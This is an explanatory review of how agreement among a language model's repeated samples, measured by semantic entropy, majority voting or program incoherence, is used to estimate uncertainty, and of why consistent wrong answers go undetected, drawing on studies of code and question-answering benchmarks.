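# When a language model repeats the same wrong answer: how agreement between samples misleads as a measure of uncertainty

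## How agreement between repeated answers is used to measure uncertainty

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly by chance, so it may give ten differently worded answers if asked the same question ten times. A widely used family of methods measures uncertainty by collecting several answers to one question, checking how many mean the same thing, and treating close agreement as a sign that the answer is right. These methods do not require knowing the right answer, and many work without access to the model's inner workings. But when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the measured uncertainty is as low as it would be for a right answer, and a system that relies on this measure accepts the mistake.

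### Sampling and temperature

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score z. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out in an account of randomness in AI agents. With a setting T, the temperature, the probability of token i is

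p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 1. At temperature T = 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 0.73. This rises to 0.88 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.62 at T = 2, so the lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the higher-scoring token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which often gives repetitive, low-quality text, according to *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026). Sampling instead draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and each output produced this way is called a sample.

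A low sampling temperature can make answers agree even when the model is uncertain. Near zero, nearly every sample is the same text, so agreement among ten samples gives no information about uncertainty. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write ten programs for each task in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Among tasks where at least some of the output was wrong, their tests detected disagreement between the programs on 54% at temperature 0.2 and 81% at temperature 1.

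Raising the temperature makes answers more varied but also worse, because the model picks less likely tokens more often. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, got their best uncertainty estimates on trivia questions at a temperature of 0.5, a compromise between variety and accuracy. Some hosted models don't let users change the temperature. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer posted an error message showing that a GPT-5 model accepts only the value 1.

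### From wording to meaning

Comparing the text of samples directly is a poor way to measure uncertainty, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. A model may produce both "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", but this difference in wording doesn't indicate uncertainty about the answer.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up example. A model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of that distribution, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now puts 0.9 of its probability on one meaning. Counting the two Paris answers as one lowers the entropy to 0.33.

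Merging answers requires a test of whether they mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used two-way entailment, which counts two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, given the question. The question is included because the word "Paris" implies nothing by itself. A smaller language model checks each pair. An answer that matches a member of an existing group joins that group, and an answer that matches none starts a new one. These groups are called semantic clusters. Compared with 300 hand-labelled examples, the smaller model's classifications were correct 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

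The clustering procedure still makes errors that depend on context. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when a television service launched. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The procedure put these answers in different clusters, so it measured uncertainty where there was probably none.

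### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over clusters:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum is over the clusters, and p(c) is the probability of cluster c. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. There are two ways to calculate p(c).

The probability-weighted form adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled texts in a cluster. This works poorly for long texts, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks rapidly with length. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probability over the tokens, then rescale so that the cluster totals add up to one.

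The counted, or discrete, form uses the fraction of samples in each cluster as p(c), instead of the model's probabilities. If ten samples split 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. If all ten samples land in one cluster, p(c) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0.

| How ten samples split | Agreement (share of the largest cluster) | Semantic entropy, in nats |
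|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Unlike a plain count of agreement, entropy also reflects how scattered the minority answers are, as the middle rows show. The two measures coincide at the top of the table.

The weighted and counted forms can give very different entropies for the same samples. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, show three programs from an older code model, all wrong and all behaving differently, with rescaled probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. Counting gives an entropy of log 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three samples. Weighting by probability gives about 0.005, which indicates near-certainty. (Sharma and David report 7.4 for this example, but their printed formula omits the factor p(c).) Over whole benchmarks,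 the difference mostly disappears. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, compared the two forms on seven models that write code and found them almost indistinguishable as predictors of correctness. This is useful because the counted form can be computed from the model's answers alone.

### Majority voting and the shared assumption

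Self-consistency, also called majority voting, is an older method related to semantic entropy, but it produces an answer rather than a number. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 such outputs per question, discarded the reasoning and took the most common final answer.

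In one example from Wang and colleagues, the model has to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 40. Two of the samples reached the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both end stretches from 60 and the other by first locating the second stop at mile 45. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated closely with accuracy, and they suggested using it to estimate uncertainty. The following year, Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy for free-text answers, which have no single number to count.

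Both methods assume that correct answers tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do. Wang and colleagues explicitly present this as a hypothesis, that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones. This is a reasonable assumption for arithmetic, where a mistake can happen at any step and each mistake leads to a different number.

Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, drew ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model and grouped them into clusters by meaning. The answers varied more in meaning when the model was wrong. On TriviaQA, a trivia set, the average number of clusters was 1.89 for questions the model got right and 3.89 for questions it got wrong. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supporting passage, the averages were much closer, at 1.27 and 1.77. If a question's ten answers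 don't all fall into one cluster, they form at least two, so an average of 1.77 means that at least 23% of the wrongly answered questions had all ten answers in a single cluster. Some of these may be grading errors, because answers were graded by word overlap with a reference answer. Even so, semantic entropy was probably zero for many of the questions the model got wrong.

### What the inventors say it misses

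Farquhar and colleagues, who popularized semantic entropy in a *Nature* paper, use it to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random draw would have changed them. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They distinguish confabulations from consistent mistakes learned from training data, such as common misconceptions, and from falsehoods told in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. Semantic entropy does not help with any of these other errors. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's press release (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

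How much this matters depends on how many mistakes are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues evaluated uncertainty scores with AUROC, the usual metric, which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent ones, which semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues inferred that confabulations were a principal category of error because semantic entropy still did best. That inference is reasonable for the models behind this average, which came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, but it may not hold for later models.

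An uncertainty score can have a good AUROC even if it misses wrong answers that the model repeats. If a score assigns zero uncertainty to every right answer and to a fifth of the wrong ones, and high uncertainty to the rest, its AUROC is 0.9, counting ties as half. But anyone who uses that score to accept the right answers will also accept that fifth of the wrong ones.

### Why programs make a good test case

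When answers are in prose, somebody has to judge whether two of them mean the same thing and whether either is true, and both judgements are open to dispute. Programs can be compared by running them on the same inputs and checking whether their outputs differ. Valentin and colleagues point out that if an input has only one right output and two programs disagree on it, at least one of them is wrong. They define incoherence as the probability that two sampled programs disagree in this way on a random input. *Code-MUE* (2026) also bases its measure on running the samples, because methods made for ordinary language often fail to distinguish a harmless rewording of code from a serious logic error.

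Code can also be tested for correctness. A program is functionally correct if it does what its specification asks on every valid input, regardless of how it is written. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for judging generated code this way in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They found that textual overlap with a reference solution is a poor substitute for functional correctness, because programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher on overlap than programs that behaved the same.

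Software testers use the word oracle for anything that determines whether an output is right, such as a reference solution or a complete test suite. A handful of tests is an incomplete oracle. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval, measured pass rates for a single attempt fell by up to 19.3%. In everyday use there is often no oracle at all, which is why people turn to agreement between answers. Experiments on code avoid this problem by withholding the answers from the uncertainty method and then using hidden tests to check its decisions.

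A measure that runs the programs can still score poorly. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) tested several measures with four models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. When a language model did the grouping, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69. An incoherence-based measure, which runs the programs, scored 0.53 to 0.69. The paper's own two measures, which also account for how often the programs' outputs differ, scored 0.79 to 0.84.

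### The pipeline

These methods all sample several answers, group them, compute an uncertainty score, and then accept or reject. Wei and colleagues do this for code. They draw twelve programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and run them on test inputs that another model wrote in advance. Programs with identical outputs go into one cluster, so the choice of inputs determines which differences are detected. They then compute an uncertainty score from the clusters. If the score is at or below a threshold, the pipeline returns a program from the largest cluster, which amounts to a majority vote. Otherwise it abstains. Returning an answer only when uncertainty is low enough is called selective generation, and choosing the threshold is a separate problem.

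A false acceptance occurs when the pipeline accepts a wrong program. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Wei and colleagues call this the false positive rate. Valentin and colleagues use "false positive" for nearly the reverse, a correct program that their check flags as faulty, so their report of no false positives does not rule out accepted wrong programs.

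Wei and colleagues illustrate false acceptance with a small task: remove numbers from the end of a list until every integer from 1 to k has turned up, and report how many steps that took. The model Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that go through the list in different ways, but all three wrongly count only the steps that remove a number from 1 to k. Because the programs behave identically, they form one cluster with a semantic entropy of zero and pass even the strictest threshold.

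## Why agreement cannot show that an answer is correct

It is unclear which bug the three list-removal programs written by Qwen3-8B contain, because Wei and colleagues describe it in two different ways. According to their figure caption, the programs count only the steps that remove a number from 1 to k, but according to their main text, the programs leave the final element out of the count. For the list 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 with k = 2, the right answer is 4, because 2, 4, 5 and 1 must be removed from the end to collect both 1 and 2. The first bug would give 2 and the second would give 3. Semantic entropy is 0 whether all three programs return 2, all return 3 or all return the correct answer, 4.

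### The score does not depend on which answer is right

The entropy formula uses only the sizes of the clusters. Suppose a model writes a correct program 90% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33 nats. If the model instead makes the mistake 90% of the time, the same two terms are added in the opposite order, so the entropy is still 0.33 nats.

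Incoherence has the same symmetry. Suppose the right and wrong programs give different outputs on every input. Two sampled programs then disagree whenever one is right and the other wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 in both cases. But the error, the probability that a sampled program gives a wrong output, is 0.1 in one case and 0.9 in the other.

| Share of right programs | Semantic entropy, in nats | Incoherence | Error |
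|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, explain that the probabilities behind entropy compare an answer only with the other answers the model might give. These probabilities would reflect the real chance of being right only if the training data matched the world and the model matched its training data, and neither holds. On trivia questions whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster, they found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as any measure must when it gives every question the same score.

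### Disagreement proves an error

Disagreement between programs is much more informative. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, the published version of their study, prove that for any task and any way of choosing inputs,

incoherence ≤ 2 × error

If two independently drawn programs give different outputs on the same random input, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong. Each program is wrong with probability equal to the error, so the probability that they disagree is at most twice the error.

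An incoherence of 0.18 therefore means the error is at least 0.09. This lower bound is close to the actual error when 90% of the programs are right, but far too low when 90% are wrong.

The extended version of the paper, *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), proves a matching result for whole programs. The probability that two programs differ on at least one input is at most twice the probability that a program is not fully correct. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same on every input, so in practice people must rely on the version with random inputs.

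Both proofs hold only if each input has a single correct output. If a task accepts any of several equally short routes, two correct programs can return different routes, so their disagreement does not show that either is wrong.

### Agreement leaves two possibilities

Low incoherence alone does not set an upper limit on the error. A model that writes the same wrong program every time has an incoherence of 0 and an error of 1, while a model that writes a correct program every time has the same incoherence and an error of 0.

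Strong agreement on an input does rule out a model that is right about half the time, but it leaves open whether the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Let e be the probability that a sampled program gets the input wrong. For a given e, incoherence (the probability that two sampled programs return different outputs) is lowest when all the wrong programs return the same output. It is then 2e(1 − e), so incoherence is always at least that. If incoherence is 0, e must be either 0 or 1. If it is 0.18, e is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

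Finding more agreement between samples doesn't show that their answer is correct. Valentin and colleagues calculate how many comparisons are enough to show that incoherence is low. If log δ / log(1 − ε) comparisons, rounded up, find no disagreement, then incoherence is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. Each comparison needs two newly sampled programs and a new input. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 299 comparisons, and none of them would find a disagreement if the model always wrote the same wrong program.

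Valentin and colleagues still regard identical behaviour on representative inputs as grounds for some confidence. The appropriate level of confidence depends on how often programs that agree are correct, which researchers can measure only on tasks with known solutions.

### Sixteen models on two benchmarks

They measured this with 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on 426 tasks from MBPP and the 164 tasks of HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task at temperature 0.6. They generated 1,000 inputs for each task by fuzzing, which here means making small random changes to the benchmark's test inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting a character. They estimated incoherence by comparing the outputs of two randomly chosen programs on each input, and error by comparing a randomly chosen program with the benchmark's reference solution.

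Averaged over the 16 models, the first comparison found some disagreement on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where the second comparison found any error. The paper's abstract describes this as detecting about two-thirds of incorrect programs, but the percentages are of tasks, not programs. On the remaining third of these tasks, the first comparison found no disagreement.

On tasks where incoherence was zero, meaning the programs appeared to agree completely, the mean error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Some of the wrong outputs may not be real mistakes. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference solutions wrong, and a randomly altered input may create a case that the description doesn't cover.

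The averages hide large differences between models, which the extended version reports individually. These are some of its HumanEval results:

| Model | Faulty tasks with some disagreement | Mean error, all tasks | Mean error, tasks with zero incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 75% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
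| LLaMA 3 8B | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |

Agreement was almost worthless as evidence of correctness for Claude 4 Opus, but strong evidence for the small LLaMA model. On the tasks where each model's own samples agreed, the LLaMA model's programs were wrong less often than Claude's, probably because the weaker model's samples agreed mainly on easy tasks. Accurate models don't all behave like Claude 4 Opus, though. DeepSeek-Coder R1 had a similar overall error, but agreement between its samples was much more informative. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the tasks are short Python functions, so the percentages may not carry over to newer models or larger programs.

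Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models by how many tasks had zero incoherence and by how many had zero error. The two rankings nearly matched, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers conclude that incoherence can reliably replace reference solutions for evaluating models. That is reasonable for ranking models, but not for judging individual outputs or even for estimating a model's error. On HumanEval, for example, Claude 4 Opus had a mean incoherence of 0.7% but a mean error of 6.3%.

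Further experiments with GPT-4o show how the detection rate depends on the number of programs:

| Programs per task | Faulty MBPP tasks detected | Faulty HumanEval tasks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Detection improves most with the second program. Going from 10 programs to 50 raised the cost of the MBPP run from about $9 to $44 and still left 19% of the faulty tasks undetected. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection on HumanEval from 56% to 76%, similar to the increase on MBPP described earlier. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 had a smaller effect, raising detection from 68% to 74% on MBPP and from 66% to 72% on HumanEval.

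### What more samples can and cannot fix

Taking more samples can reveal disagreement when a model gives a wrong answer often but not always. If it gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With fifty samples, the probability is 0.5%. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the samples will agree no matter how many are taken.

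For majority voting, more samples can make the result worse. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample has a 40% chance of being right. A majority of 11 samples is right only if at least six of them are, which has a probability of

Σ C(11, h) × 0.4ʰ × 0.6¹¹⁻ʰ, for h from 6 to 11

Here C(11, h) is the number of ways to choose which h samples are right. The sum is 0.25, so the vote is right 25% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

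| Number of samples | Vote is right, if each sample is right 40% of the time | Vote is right, if each sample is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 21 | 17% | 83% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

The right-hand column illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic argument for majority decisions. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents the theorem for independent voters who choose between two options and who each have the same better-than-even chance of being right. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100%. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero instead.

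With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the rest are split among the wrong ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, the vote's accuracy on the question falls to zero, even though the chance that at least one sample is right keeps rising.

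Bay and Yearick examined 256 answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one answer was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%, a figure that had levelled off by about 64 samples per problem. More than half of the answers were right on only 20% of the problems, so when the most common answer was right, it was often because the mistakes were spread across many different answers.

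### Independent samples, correlated results

In ordinary repeated sampling, each answer is a separate draw from the same probability distribution. The samples for a given question are therefore independent, and repeated mistakes don't come from one sample influencing another. But the distribution belongs to the model, so ten samples are evidence about what the model tends to answer, not ten independent opinions about the truth.

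Correlation appears when results from many questions are pooled. Some questions are easy for the model and others are hard, so if one sample is right, another sample for the same question is more likely than average to be right too. Let s be the average accuracy and ρ the correlation between two samples' correctness when the question is chosen at random. The variance of the share of right answers among n samples is then

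s(1 − s)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For independent samples the variance would be s(1 − s)/n. The correlated samples therefore estimate accuracy only as precisely as a smaller number of independent ones. This is the effective number of samples:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula requires every sample to have the same overall chance s of being right. It also assumes that every pair of samples has the same correlation ρ, though Bay and Yearick show that the average over pairs can be used instead. However many samples there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

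In released results from two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks, the correlation ρ ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. At ρ = 0.47, ten samples of a question give as much information about a model's accuracy as 1.9 independent ones, and ten thousand give as much as 2.1. To estimate accuracy, it is therefore better to add questions than samples. For a fixed question, however, Bay and Yearick estimated a negligible correlation of about 0.0007 between samples from the same session.

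The formula applies to estimating accuracy and does not predict how well a vote will do, although others have used it to explain voting results. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, had GPT-4o-mini answer 190 of the harder problems from a mathematics benchmark. Single answers were right 64.1% of the time, and majority votes of 17 answers were right 63.9% of the time. Shu calls this consistent with Bay and Yearick's limit. A more direct explanation is that problems differ in difficulty. If every problem had a 64% chance of a right answer, a majority vote of 17 would be right nearly 90% of the time. If the model always solved the same 64% of the problems and always failed the rest, voting would change nothing. Results can fall between these extremes. On programming problems, Shu found that a majority vote of 25 raised another model's accuracy from 68.3%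 to 73.8%.

Differences in difficulty also make unanimous mistakes far more common than they would be if mistakes were independent. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations in which a shared random factor makes some questions harder for all the advisers. All 14 were wrong on about one question in 2,000 when the correlation in the underlying variables was 0.2, and on one in 66 when it was 0.5. The advisers were simulated, but the same reasoning applies to samples from one model.

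### The uncertainty that one model leaves out

Semantic entropy from a single model also leaves out uncertainty about whether that model is the right one to rely on. Wei and colleagues show this with a standard identity from information theory. Suppose several models could plausibly be used, and pool their answers to a question into one distribution. Then

total entropy = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models

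The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It measures how much our uncertainty about the answer would fall if we knew which model produced it.

For example, one model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and a second model does the reverse. Each has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so their average is also 0.33. The pooled answers split evenly, with an entropy of 0.69, so disagreement between the models contributes the remaining 0.37 (calculated before rounding). If the first model instead always answers A and the second always answers B, the average entropy is 0 and all 0.69 comes from disagreement between them.

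Semantic entropy computed from one model estimates only that model's part of the first term. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer, no matter how many other models would answer differently. Ensemble semantic entropy, covered in a later section, addresses this by pooling samples from several models. But even the total of the two terms measures only disagreement, so both terms are zero if all the models give the same wrong answer.

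### Aleatoric or epistemic?

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, for example when a question is ambiguous, and a better model can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty repeated sampling measures. Wei and colleagues call the entropy within a model aleatoric and the disagreement between models epistemic. Ma and colleagues also say that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement between one model's samples as an aleatoric measure that falls to near zero when the model repeats a wrong answer.

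Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) apply the labels the other way round in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*. They follow a 2024 method by Hou and colleagues that keeps one model and varies the interpretation of the question. For example, a model asked who has won the most World Series in baseball might name a team or a player. Walha and colleagues call the variation between interpretations aleatoric, because it comes from the question, and call any uncertainty that remains once the interpretation is fixed epistemic, because it comes from the model. The mathematical identity is the same, but the average entropy is now the epistemic part.

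For factual questions with one clear answer, the second labelling fits the ordinary definitions better. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model alternates between two protein variants when asked for the target of sotorasib. The question is unambiguous, and a model that had learned the answer would not alternate. Calling this uncertainty aleatoric would suggest that it can't be reduced.

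Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that common definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty contradict each other. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models that make opposite predictions. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under definitions based on disagreement, but close to zero under definitions based on how many models remain plausible. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the estimates measured nearly the same thing.

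## How often models repeat the same wrong answer

Measurements of repeated mistakes can look contradictory because researchers count them in different ways. In one experiment, models repeated most of their mistakes, but they repeated far more right answers, so nearly all the repeated answers were right.

### One experiment, three measures

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance exam questions and calculations from financial tables. They asked each question in its original form and in three altered versions, for example with the options reordered. They scored the agreement between the four answers from 0 to 1 and treated 0.8 or more as high.

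| | High agreement | Low agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 19,579 | 1,577 | 21,156 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 | 2,014 |
| Total | 20,792 | 2,378 | 23,170 |

Agreement was high for 60% of the wrong answers (1,213 of 2,014), so a pipeline that accepts every high-agreement answer would have a false acceptance rate of 60%. It would still lower the error rate from 8.7% across all answers to 5.8% among those it accepts (1,213 of 20,792), because 34% of the low-agreement answers were wrong.

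Agreement was high for 92.5% of right answers and 60.2% of wrong ones. If agreement is scored only as high or low, its AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones is 0.66, with ties counted as half.

The first two percentages are linked by the overall error rate:

share of agreeing answers that are wrong = share of errors that agree × overall error rate / share of all answers that agree

Here, the share of high-agreement answers that are wrong is 0.602 × 0.087 / 0.897 = 0.058. If the questions were harder and half of all answers were wrong, but right and wrong answers each had high agreement as often as before, that share would rise to 39%, while the AUROC would still be 0.66.

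Zhang, Gondara and Novikova argue that these errors are not borderline cases, because raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 hardly changes how many there are. This is weak evidence, because with four answers to a multiple-choice question, a single dissenting answer lowers their score to 0.59 and no score between 0.59 and 1 is possible. For these questions, the number of errors cannot change over that range. The 23,170 observations also come from only 200 questions per dataset, so the same mistake can be counted many times. Because the prompts varied, the figures may differ from those for ordinary repeated sampling.

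### The share of errors that models repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines repeated mistakes strictly. The model first answers a question by greedy decoding. If that answer is wrong, the researchers draw 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and compare their meanings using two-way entailment. The mistake is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same as the greedy answer, and an inconsistent error if any sample differs. Even a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would produce 15 matching samples only 46% of the time.

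Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which resampling would miss, therefore made up a larger share of the bigger models' errors.

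It is less clear whether larger models repeat the same errors as smaller ones. The number of repeated errors could stay steady even if a larger model corrects many of them, because it could also start giving the same wrong answer to questions on which a smaller model's answers varied. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since a model that reliably gives the true answer to a mislabelled question counts as self-consistently wrong, and scaling would not fix that. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of their automatic grades by hand and disagreed with one, but this doesn't test the answer key.

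To see how many wrong programs behave alike, Wei and colleagues had GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B each write six programs for every easy problem in LiveCodeBench. They grouped the programs by their outputs on the benchmark's hidden tests. Among problems where at least three of a model's six programs were wrong, at least five shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B.

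These percentages cover only problems that the model mostly or often fails. They don't measure the share of all problems that have a repeated error, or the share of agreeing programs that are wrong. They also include problems where one program differed from the others. A five-to-one split has a semantic entropy of 0.45 nats, so a pipeline with a strict enough threshold would reject some of these cases.

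Some stronger models repeat fewer of their mistakes. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled several models five times on each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Ku writes that when these models miss a question, they typically choose the same wrong option all five times, but the paper's counts contradict this for GPT-5. About 28 of GPT-5's first answers were wrong, and a majority vote across the five samples corrected 18 of them without making any right answers wrong. GPT-5 therefore gave the same wrong answer all five times on at most about 10 questions. For Claude Opus 4, the vote corrected 13 of about 30 wrong first answers.

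### How often agreeing answers are wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers for an assignment, sampling 50 at temperature 1 for each question and setup. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

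The table shows results for GPQA. The answer is the most common one among the 50 samples, and agreement is high if at least 80% of them gave it. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Wrong answers overall | Answers with high agreement | Wrong among those | Share of all errors with high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 47% |
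| gpt-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

Samples from the largest model, gpt-4.1, agreed most often, but the model was no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini. Keeping only its high-agreement answers would reduce its error rate from 52% to 48%, which hardly justifies drawing 50 samples. The same filter would reduce gpt-4.1-mini's error rate from 48% to 36%.

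Many of these errors recurred when different participants used their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question. "Confidently wrong" means that at least 80% of its samples agreed and at most 30% were right. On average, though, only about 2.5 participants ran each question in a given setup.

#### Agreement on a letter

In a multiple-choice test, samples can agree because the model tends to pick a particular position in the list. To check this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, 12 with each letter as the correct answer, and sampled 50 answers with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders.

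The most common answer had the same content in all three orders of the options on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was there, compared with an expected 25%. Shuffling also lowered accuracy from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1, although these drops are uncertain because there were so few questions. Some of the agreement on GPQA therefore comes from an option's position in the list rather than its content, which would not happen with free-text answers or programs.

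#### The limits of coursework data

The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, so their runs are not fully independent. Nobody recorded which version of each model the participants used or when they used it. Ding also notes that some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, which makes confident errors look more common than they are.

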